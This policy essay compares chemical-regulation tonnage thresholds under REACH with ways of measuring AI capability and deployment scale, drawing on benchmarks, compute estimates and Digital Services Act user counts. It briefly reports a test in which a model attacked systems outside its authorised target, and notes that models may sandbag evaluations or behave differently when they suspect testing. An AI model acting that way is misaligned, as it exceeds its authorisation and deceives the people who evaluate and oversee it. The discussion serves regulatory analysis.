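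A firm can also switch to a different chemical. A paint maker that needs 120 tonnes of a solvent might buy 60 tonnes of it and 60 tonnes of a less-studied one, and both suppliers might then stay under 100 tonnes. This may be the most harmful response, because it replaces some of the exposure to the first solvent with exposure to one that may be worse. By comparison, cutting sales from 130 tonnes to 99 reduces exposure by about a quarter, which partly compensates for the missing tests, and splitting a company leaves exposure unchanged. There is again little evidence of how common switching is.

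### Ways to soften a cliff

Averaging volume over several years, as REACH did for older substances, makes a sudden downgrade harder, but it responds slowly to growth. A firm that sells 40, 80 and then 160 tonnes has a three-year average of 93, so it would start its fourth year in the band below 100 tonnes even if it was about to sell 320. Requirements also still jump at the threshold, and a firm can hold its average at 99 tonnes as easily as its yearly total.

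A regulator could instead make a band harder to leave than to enter, for example by having firms enter at 100 tonnes and leave only below 80. In the earlier example, though, a firm at 105 tonnes that had not yet paid for the tests would still rather give up 25 tonnes, worth €25,000 a year, than pay €39,900. The exit limit would have to be about 65 tonnes to make paying the better choice. A firm whose market had really shrunk to 70 tonnes would then have to run animal tests meant for larger volumes.

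Britain's version of REACH used an extreme form of this rule for its registration deadlines. *The latest UK REACH update tonnage band thresholds*, by the consultancy CIRS, gives the example of a firm that sells 990 tonnes in 2021 and 1,001 in 2022. Under the deadlines then in force, the extra 11 tonnes brought the firm's full registration forward from October 2025 to October 2023, even if sales fell again the next year. This gave companies that knew about the rule more reason than before to stay below 1,000 tonnes, but CIRS warned that many might not know.

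Duties that rose gradually with tonnage would remove the jump, but a firm cannot run part of a 90-day rat study. A regulator could instead add more bands, with one or two tests at each limit, to replace one large cliff with several small ones. Or it could charge a levy per tonne and commission the tests itself. At €300 a tonne, a firm would pay €29,700 at 99 tonnes and €30,300 at 101, so it would have no reason to stay just below 100. But makers of well-studied chemicals would then pay for tests on other firms' products, and the authorities, rather than the firms, would have to investigate each chemical.

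Counting the total volume from all firms, as Japan does, removes any benefit from splitting. This works in Japan because officials add up the volumes and do most of the assessment. Under REACH, firms pay for the tests, so a company with 5 tonnes could face a large bill because a competitor had expanded. It could not plan for this without knowing its competitors' sales, which are usually confidential. Adding up only the volumes of companies with the same owner looks like the best trade-off among these repairs. It would miss unrelated firms and require inspectors to trace ownership, but it would stop owners from splitting volume among their own companies, the one response that avoids testing without reducing anyone's exposure.

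There is also a good case for leaving cliffs alone. A firm knows in advance what it owes at 99 tonnes and at 101, and an inspector needs a precise figure only for firms near a limit, whereas a levy per tonne would require precise figures from everyone. The distortion is confined to a limited range of volumes. If firms that could sell 100 to 1,000 tonnes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and all face the costs in the example, about 15% of them would stay below 100 tonnes. The share falls to 4% if four firms share the tests, but rises to 48% for sole makers with a margin of only €200 a tonne, so the case is much weaker for cheap bulk chemicals.

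The appeal cases weaken the argument from certainty, however. ECHA's one-year test was as clear and easy to apply as the tonnage limit, but the Board replaced it with an inquiry into contracts, forecasts and motives. A cliff is simple to enforce only if the regulator can also use a simple rule to decide which side a firm is on.

### The REACH revision

The European Commission promised a full revision of REACH in 2020 and postponed it several times. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), environment commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not propose the revision, because firms needed legal certainty and predictability.

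This leaves in place the tonnage limits and the 10-tonne threshold for a chemical safety report, which critics of the gap at low volumes would like to lower. Britain has considered lowering the threshold under its own version of the law. *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs* (2023) examined whether to require the reports from 1 tonne, and the review had to consider their cost to firms and who would bear it.

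The Commission can still make smaller changes without the Parliament and the Council, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. It can amend REACH's annexes, which list the tests for each band, so it could make a cliff higher or lower but could not change the tonnage at which it occurs. In September, Lorusso (2026) reported in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* that it was not yet clear which changes the Commission would pursue.

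One candidate is a mixture assessment factor, which would make the assessment of each chemical stricter because people are exposed to many others at the same time. Lorusso notes that in August 2026 the Commission's environment department drew attention to research in favour of it. One version would divide an acceptable total risk among chemicals according to how much each contributes. That would address part of the problem with switching, since two similar solvents at 60 tonnes each would no longer be assessed as if each were the only one. But a factor applied in the safety report would not cover chemicals below 10 tonnes.

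## Measuring AI capability as the hazard input

No measure of AI capability is as stable as tonnage. A tonnage limit encourages evasion, but a tonne is the same in every factory and every year. Regulators could measure capability in three ways: by training compute, by a general score built from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), or by tests of specific dangerous abilities.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Available | Main weakness |
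|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the model and its training data, or chips and running time | Number of operations (FLOP) | Before training | The link to capability keeps changing |
| General capability score | Results on several benchmarks | One number | After training | Depends on the test setup and hides specific dangers |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Attempts at tasks in biology, hacking or autonomous work | A success rate for each danger | After training | Covers only dangers that someone has thought to test |

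### Counting operations

The best argument for using compute is that it can be estimated before a large model is trained, because developers have to reserve thousands of chips in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimates that a developer can tell one to three weeks before the main training run that a model will cross a threshold. A regulator could then ask for safety plans before the model exists.

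The figure is also hard to dispute, because there are two ways to calculate it. The first uses the model's parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens, or fragments of words, in its training data. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. Total compute is therefore

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

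where *N* is the number of parameters in use and *D* the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and the share of peak speed they achieved. Across 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little when thresholds are powers of ten. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures and regulators to use their geometric mean.

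Which operations to count is more open to dispute. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so including the search makes the total over 500 times larger. Erben and colleagues would include it because the games were useful mainly for training that program. They would leave out the operations used to generate data that any developer could reuse.

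That exclusion matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output. If the output is ordinary reusable text, the small model's total omits the larger model's compute, even though the small model benefits from it.

Compute closely tracks how well a model predicts the next token, but it is only weakly related to average performance across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. They add that small models still seem less flexible across subjects than large ones. But a model trained for one dangerous task may not need that flexibility.

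Specialised systems have kept improving. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in a visual puzzle contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that all the winning programs can run offline.

The training total excludes inference-time computation, the work a model does while answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results at several levels of reasoning effort on a set of games whose rules and goals the model has to discover by playing. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, with the same training compute. The whole test also cost less at maximum effort, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves. Erben and colleagues leave inference-time computation out of their thresholds because it mostly takes place after the developer has released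 the model.

*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI developer Cohere, objects that compute is not the same as capability, and that capability is not the same as risk. The second objection is a reason to add a measure of exposure, not to drop compute. The first is more damaging, but it matters less if regulators use compute to decide who has to investigate first, as the EU chemicals regulation REACH uses tonnage.

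### One number from many tests

The JRC also commissioned a method for measuring capability directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) demonstrates the method on 33 models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

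They standardise the results on each benchmark by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results on which the models differ most. To score a new model, they write each result as a fraction from 0 to 1, multiply it by that benchmark's weight, add up the four products and subtract 5.25. The calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4o is as follows.

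| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The products total 6.23, which gives a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights.

In Hobbhahn and colleagues' approach, the regulator picks a reference model, such as GPT-4o, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. To save money, they would test in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the most expensive tests, in which models work as agents on software and machine-learning tasks, would come last.

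The ranking is fairly robust. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changed the order of only 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. But a regulator cares most about the order near the cut-off, where small differences matter. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have passed the cut-off with about three more percentage points on the programming test.

This method and the compute threshold can give different results for the same model. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the AI Act's presumption threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it scored only 0.52, far below GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the threshold, but the model scored 1.83.

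The demonstration also badly misranked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. R1 came 31st of 33, while V3 came fifth. R1 kept reaching its output limit before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their table a proof of concept with known failures, and a regulator would have to run the tests much more carefully. Still, a grade assigned automatically from the table would have put one of the strongest models of early 2025 near the bottom.

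### How the test setup changes the score

The R1 error was an accident, but even a competent tester has to choose a setup, and that choice can matter more than the model. An important part of the setup is the harness, the software that passes information to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. A second version, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

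Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan moves. They reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's November 2026 results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

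| Model | Games | Simpler setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.33% | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

With a cut-off at 80%, each model would be below it on the simpler setup and above it on the adapted one.

A model's effort setting also affects its score on general indices. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but one setting lower it ties with its rivals at 62.

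Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a reasonable standard setup is enough because their method needs only relative differences between models. That works for ranking if the setup suits all the models about equally well, which it did not for R1. The argument is weaker if the score stands for hazard, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the setup that works best. Japan's officials use the lowest toxic concentration found in any of their tests on aquatic life, rather than a typical one. The AI equivalent would be the best result anyone has obtained from the model, though a developer could then move up a grade because of someone else's clever software.

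### Testing for specific dangers

An accurate general capability score can still be a poor measure of hazard, because strong results in mathematics can offset weak results in biology. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities. EPA avoided this problem with chemicals by taking the worst rank across all toxic effects. An AI regulator could likewise test for help with biological weapons, for hacking and for dangerous autonomous behaviour, and base the hazard class on the worst result. Identifying the worst result requires a shared scale, so officials would have to decide which hacking result is as serious as which biology result.

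Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has shown that dangerous ability can change separately from general ability. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that general performance still improved on the previous model, Kimi K3. A regulator who relied on a general score would give Moonshot little or no credit for removing the material.

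The divergence was small, however. The share of hacking tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved far more than Kimi K3, which had solved only 33%. Hacking ability probably depends largely on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. General and dangerous ability will therefore often rise together, so a general score can help a regulator choose which models to test for specific dangers.

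Dangerous-capability tests also cannot distinguish between models that reach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so a more capable model could not score higher. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, that the tester used a poor setup or that the developer arranged for the model to underperform.

Measuring autonomy also requires separating what a model can do from what it tends to do, which is a further difficulty. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked outside its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good news about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, but it does not show that the model would be unable to carry out such an attack if a user asked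 for one. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Capability after release

AI models are routinely changed after release in ways that alter their hazard. A chemical's hazard rarely changes after it leaves the factory, though a firm can change it by, for example, grinding an insoluble solid into nanoparticles.

Users can give a model new tools without altering it. Zeng and colleagues, who did not work for OpenAI, used their own harness to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. A safety test that OpenAI ran before release could not have included that harness.

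Further training can change a model more deeply. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. This stage used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form of it took about 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, but DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues write that they probably would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

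Outsiders can also do this training once a developer publishes the model's weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, which would let others retrain it on the kind of cyberattack material that Moonshot left out. The score of 81% therefore describes the model at release and may be too low for later versions. A regulator could require new tests after major changes, but there may be nobody who knows about every version of an open-weight model, let alone tests them all.

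### Why fixed cut-offs age

Capability cut-offs go out of date even if no individual model changes. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup. No model would have reached a 50% cut-off for months, and then a leading model would suddenly have passed it. Both JRC studies recommend reviewing thresholds every six months, which might have been slightly too slow in this case.

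It isn't clear whether a compute cut-off should rise or fall. Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year (an invented figure), while the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, in line with the four- to five-fold growth that Erben and colleagues report for notable models from 2018 to 2024.

| Aim of the threshold | Calculation | Threshold after three years |
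|---|---|---|
| Catch the same capability as today | 10^25 ÷ 3³ | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Catch the same distance from the frontier | 10^25 × 4.5³ | 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The two answers differ by a factor of about 2,500. Erben and colleagues prefer to follow the frontier, using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, mainly because a regulator cannot examine 2,000 models properly, and their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

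The AI Act supports this reading, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model can therefore lose its high grade simply because competitors have released better ones. But a model that could help a novice make a pathogen last year can still do so, just as a nerve agent remains dangerous after someone invents a deadlier one. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt, for instance by using other AI models for defence. That seems plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, but less so for biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch. A moving cut-off is therefore suitable for deciding which new models to study first, while a fixed one is better for abilities whose danger does not fade.

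### Whether any capability score is a ratio scale

Multiplying capability by the number of users requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, and the score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose does not have one. Because they standardise every benchmark, a score of 0 means average among their 33 models, and about half the models score below it. Claude 3 Haiku scores −0.53, so multiplying its score by its number of users would lower its risk grade as more people used it.

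The ratios between scores are arbitrary. OpenAI's o1-preview scores 2.79 and GPT-4o scores 0.99, which makes o1-preview look 2.8 times as capable. A simpler method from Hobbhahn and colleagues, close to a plain average of the four results, gives the two models 0.80 and 0.64, a ratio of about 1.3. If o1-preview had 100 million users and GPT-4o had 200 million (invented figures), multiplying score by users would rank o1-preview as riskier under the first method and GPT-4o as riskier under the second.

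| | o1-preview, 100 million users | GPT-4o, 200 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component score × millions of users | 279 | 199 |
| Average result × millions of users | 80 | 128 |

A plain percentage has a meaningful zero only as a count of correct answers, not as a measure of capability. Someone who guesses at random on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, gets about 10%. Replacing easy questions with hard ones would also lower every model's percentage without changing what any of them can do. It is safest to treat such scores as ordinal, and even the order can depend on the test setup.

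The capability measure closest to a ratio scale is probably the time horizon used by the evaluator METR. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The scale has a true zero, and four hours is twice two hours in any unit. But the measure comes mainly from software tasks, and nobody has shown that doubling the time horizon doubles the possible harm.

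A regulator who multiplied hours by users would have to choose how heavily to weight capability. Suppose one model has a time horizon (*h*) of 8 hours and 10 million users (*e*), and another has a horizon of 2 hours and 60 million users. The second ranks higher if risk is *he*, by 120 to 80, but the first ranks higher if risk is *h*²*e*, by 640 to 240. Until there is evidence for one exponent over another, a few ordered capability classes are easier to defend than a score made by multiplication. The classes would be defined by what a model can do, such as finding a known type of software flaw or writing a working attack without help.

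## Measuring deployment scale as the exposure input

Most companies that offer an AI model already keep records of how many people use it, so counting users looks easier than measuring what the model can do. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a user and which company does the counting. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, and they base a reporting scheme for the AI Act on that definition. They count people because they mainly worry that a biased model could gradually shift its users' beliefs.

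### Monthly reports from every host

Under the scheme, the host reports. The host is whoever makes a model available to other people, whether or not it developed the model. It could be a chatbot company, a cloud firm that sells access to other developers' models, or an employer that runs a model for its staff. Each month, the host would count users separately for each model and each route of access, such as an API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

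| Route of access | What the host counts each month | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| App or website with accounts | Registered users who send more than *N* requests | Small, since one account is usually one person |
| App or website without accounts | Internet (IP) addresses that send more than *N* requests | One person may use several addresses, and a whole school may share one |
| API | Customers that make more than *N* requests | One customer may serve millions of people |

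The regulator would add up the figures for each model across all hosts and compare the total with a trigger, which Röttger and colleagues expect to be in the millions of users. Small hosts would not have to report. The cut-off would probably be in the thousands of users, which would leave hundreds of hosts reporting. Nobody knows how many hosts there are or how many people each one serves, so hosts would start reporting several months before the trigger or the cut-off was set. Röttger and colleagues don't examine whether the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand such reports.

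The choice of *N* can matter as much as the trigger. Röttger and colleagues want *N* above 1, to leave out people who tried a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Suppose 60 million people use a model in a month, of whom 20 million send one or two requests, 25 million send between 3 and 20, and 15 million send more than 20. The model's reach is 40 million if *N* is 2, but 15 million if *N* is 20.

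Röttger and colleagues reject public data, such as downloads from Hugging Face (a site for sharing model files), as an alternative to relying on hosts. They argue that downloads don't show how many people used a model in a given month or how many of them were in the EU, and that closed models have no downloads. They reject surveys mainly because the AI Act regulates specific models, while most people know only the name of their chatbot. A survey could estimate how many people use ChatGPT, but not how many use the version of its model called gpt-4o-2024-08-06. It would also need a large sample in every member state, every month. These problems rule out surveys for setting grades, but a regulator could still use them to check hosts' reports. If a survey found 10 million users of a chatbot whose host had reported 2 million, an inspector could investigate that host.

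The largest undercount comes from APIs. If a homework app with 4 million pupils runs on a model through one API account, the company selling access counts one customer. Röttger and colleagues treat the app as a host too, so it has to report its own 4 million. This works only if the regulator knows the app exists. Asking API sellers to name their largest customers would help.

Adding up reports from many hosts creates the opposite error, because the same person may use a model through an app at home and through an employer's assistant at work. If host *i* reports *u*ᵢ users, the true reach *R* lies somewhere in the range

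max(*u*ᵢ) ≤ *R* ≤ Σ *u*ᵢ.

If three hosts report 3, 2 and 1 million users, the model's reach could be anything from 3 to 6 million, depending on how many people use more than one host. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible overall, which is plausible for a model with one dominant host. But if the trigger were 5 million, the grade in this example would depend on the overlap, which nobody could measure unless the hosts compared their users' identities.

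### Who counts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, already bases duties on user numbers. A service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, has to assess and reduce the risks it creates for society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Services publish their average user numbers every six months, and the Commission designates those that reach the threshold. According to Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*, the maximum fine for a breach is 6% of worldwide yearly turnover.

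The DSA counts "active recipients", a much broader group than the users in the reach scheme. The law scholar Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that this group includes anyone exposed to a platform's content, even if they don't click on anything. A platform can't exclude visitors for not registering, buying anything or accepting cookies. It should exclude bots and avoid counting the same person twice where possible, and it may ignore accidental visits. The minimum length of a visit can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service.

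The fashion retailer Zalando tested these rules in court. It sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the part of its business that hosts other sellers is an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando claimed that only about 30 million of them counted, based on the other sellers' share of sales. The EU's General Court (2025) accepted the Commission's figure of 83 million. When Zalando and another seller offered the same product, both offers appeared on one page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing an option such as size. Since Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen other sellers' information, the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

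According to Garot, the court also held that overcounting causes no problem for designation, which depends only on whether a service is above a threshold, whereas undercounting would defeat the law's purpose. That argument is strange in this case, because one figure was above the threshold and the other was below it. The better justification is that Zalando designed the pages and kept the records, so it should bear the consequences of being unable to separate its users. The same principle would suit a chatbot that passes each question to one of several AI models. Its host would count every user towards every model unless it kept records of which model had answered whom.

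Zalando has appealed to the EU's highest court, and so has Amazon, which lost a similar case. On 14 October 2026, the General Court ruled against the pornography site Stripchat. Its arguments included legal certainty and equal treatment, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). Pornhub's challenge was still pending on 18 October, according to Peers.

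Companies also complain that the DSA doesn't prescribe a counting method. The Commission also uses user numbers to share out the cost of its supervision, and it made its own estimates for this purpose. According to the General Court's judgment in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), it relied on two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. The court accepted the use of outside estimates, but annulled the fees charged to TikTok and Meta because the Commission should have set out its method in a separate legal act, and gave it a year to do so. The Commission appealed. In February, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission had made setting out the method a lower priority. The EU has already written a counting method for its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology firms.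 It is in the act's annex, which the compliance firm Prighter reprints.

### Figures near 45 million

Some services have reported numbers very close to the threshold. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, notes that the gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users and the pornography site XNXX exactly 45 million. The Commission publishes these figures but cautions that the companies supplied them and that it has not endorsed their counting methods.

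The messaging company Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, below the 45 million threshold, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). In August it stopped giving a number and said only that its relevant services had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users, as quoted in The European Conservative's *Telegram Facing Greater Scrutiny from Brussels*. The Commission asked for a precise figure, and its Joint Research Centre began a technical investigation, as Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* reported.

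Outside data did not settle the question. Similarweb estimated that Telegram's app had 50.7 million monthly Android users in just seven EU countries, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (2024). But private messages don't count under the DSA, and only Telegram knows how many of those users also viewed its public channels. Replying to a European Parliament question that year, the Commission confirmed that it had not designated Telegram. It later dealt with the same problem at WhatsApp by counting only users of Channels, the app's public broadcasting feature. Channels averaged 51.7 million EU users in the first half of 2025, as PYMNTS reported, and the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp very large online platform under Digital Services Act* excludes private messaging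 from the designation.

These cases don't show that services hold their user numbers down. Testing for bunching below 45 million would require exact figures from every service near the threshold, and some publish none. The photo site Pexels states only that it had fewer than 45 million users a month from January to June 2026, which would be true whether it had 2 million or 44.9 million.

A service can also drop below the threshold and lose its extra duties. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation on 27 May 2025, and the extra duties stopped four months later. Röttger and colleagues want a similar rule for hosts, which would have to keep reporting until they could show they had fallen below the cut-off.

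### ChatGPT's search function

The DSA's user threshold was first applied to an AI chatbot in August 2026. OpenAI publishes the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's web search.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

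The first two figures appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has to meet the additional obligations by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

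The figure of 41.3 million is just below the threshold mostly because it is a six-month average. If the number of users grew at a steady rate from October 2024 to September 2025, it rose by about 20% a month, and around 60 million people used the search function in March 2025 alone. The average therefore stayed below the threshold for a while after monthly use had crossed it, just as a three-year average of tonnage can keep a growing chemical firm in a lower band.

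Most of the delay came later. OpenAI's average was far above 45 million by September 2025, but the designation took another 11 months, and the duties start about four months after that. The Commission first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is, and it was still assessing this in April 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). An AI rule that named general-purpose models from the start would avoid that question, and monthly reports would show growth sooner. But even a quick regulator would need some months to check the figures and give the firm time to comply, and the number of users could double again meanwhile.

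The DSA count also covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that they are only part of its EU user base. They think OpenAI may have to assess the risks of the chat function anyway, as a "related system", but that remains to be seen. The count also can't give the reach of any single AI model, because a service keeps its users when it replaces one model with another. Röttger and colleagues' method has the reverse problem because it counts each model version separately. If a chatbot's 6 million users were spread evenly over three versions, the method would give each version a reach of 2 million.

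User counts are also a rough guide to volume. When the Commission designated ChatGPT's search function, it had 44% as many declared EU users as Google Search. Worldwide, ChatGPT handles only about one search-like query for every five on Google, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The two ratios cover different places and OpenAI has not explained how it made the second comparison, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Volume per user also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it.

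### Four cases that are hard to count

Regulators could measure deployment scale in other ways, such as by tokens processed, running copies, revenue or downloads. The table below compares these measures for an ordinary chatbot and four harder cases. All the figures are invented and assume that a chatbot user accounts for 40,000 tokens a month, developers who charge for their models earn $5 per million tokens, and a running copy produces 50 tokens a second. An agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by itself, uses one copy continuously.

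| Case | Users | Tokens a month | Running copies | Developer's monthly revenue | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with 1 million users | 1,000,000 | 40 billion | 310 | $200,000 | 0 |
| Open-weight model on 3,000 hosts with 900 users each | 2,700,000 | 108 billion | 830 | $0 | 3,000 |
| Model used only by its developer's 3,000 staff, who run 20,000 agents | 3,000 | 2.6 trillion | 20,000 | $0 | 0 |
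| One customer that runs 10,000 agents | 1 | 1.3 trillion | 10,000 | $6.5 million | 0 |
| News site where 50 staff use AI to write 10,000 articles for 5 million readers | 50 | 20 million | Fewer than 1 | $100 | 0 |

**Open-weight models.** Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can host it. Röttger and colleagues' scheme handles this better than REACH because the regulator adds up all the hosts' users. But if hosts with fewer than 1,000 users don't have to report, the count for the model in the table is zero. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large hosts to serve most users, in which case the undercount would be small. The scheme could not fully test that expectation, because hosts below the cut-off would not report.

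The number of downloads in this case would be 3,000 whether each host had nine users or 9 million. Revenue doesn't help either, because the developer may earn nothing from other people's hosting. Counting tokens leaves the same gap as counting users, because both require reports from the same hosts. None of these measures works well for models that run on a person's own device. The scheme leaves out people who host a model only for themselves, on the grounds that they are too few to matter when the trigger is in the millions. That may change if phone makers install capable models on every handset, and the regulator would then do better to count handsets.

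A developer could also move up a grade because outsiders had made its model popular, and it would be unable to reduce the number of users. Japan's national tonnage totals have the same drawback for chemical firms, but officials there do most of the extra work.

**Use inside the developer.** The scheme covers private hosting, so the developer would count its own staff, but 3,000 people are far below a trigger in the millions. That count is correct for measuring how many people's beliefs the model might shift, but it doesn't show what 20,000 agents are doing on the company's network or whether they could affect anything outside it. Counts of tokens and running copies would at least show heavy activity, but only the developer has those figures, and there are no customer invoices to check them against. As with contained intermediates under REACH, no measure of scale can replace inspecting the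 containment.

In the API count, a firm that runs 10,000 agents is one user, the same as a student with a weekend project. It would also be one business user under the AI Act, which uses a figure of 10,000 registered business users. Yet in the example, its agents process 32 times as many tokens as a million people chatting. Tokens are the best of the five measures here. They are also the easiest to audit, because hosts commonly bill API customers by the token.

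The number of running copies provides similar information but is harder to define. One set of weights loaded into memory can serve many agents at once, so an engineer might count a few hundred copies where a customer counts 10,000 agents. Token counts are also imperfect because a better model may need fewer tokens for the same task, just as GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves to finish ARC Prize's games at its highest effort setting. Nor do token counts reflect how risky a task is, since 10,000 agents correcting spelling could use as many tokens as 10,000 looking for ways into other people's computers.

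**Readers who never use AI.** The news site's articles take about $100 worth of tokens and reach 5 million people, five times as many as the chatbot. None of the five measures counts these readers, and Röttger and colleagues deliberately exclude them from their definition of reach.

The DSA shows that people who merely see content can be counted, provided they are counted as users of the service that displays it. If AI-written posts spread on a large social network, everyone who sees them already counts as a user of the network, and the network has to assess the risk. The news site would probably not be covered, because by the reasoning in the Zalando case, a company that publishes its own material is not a platform, however many people read it. Still, it seems better to leave audiences to the rules for platforms and publishers than to define a model's reach so broadly that it includes everyone.

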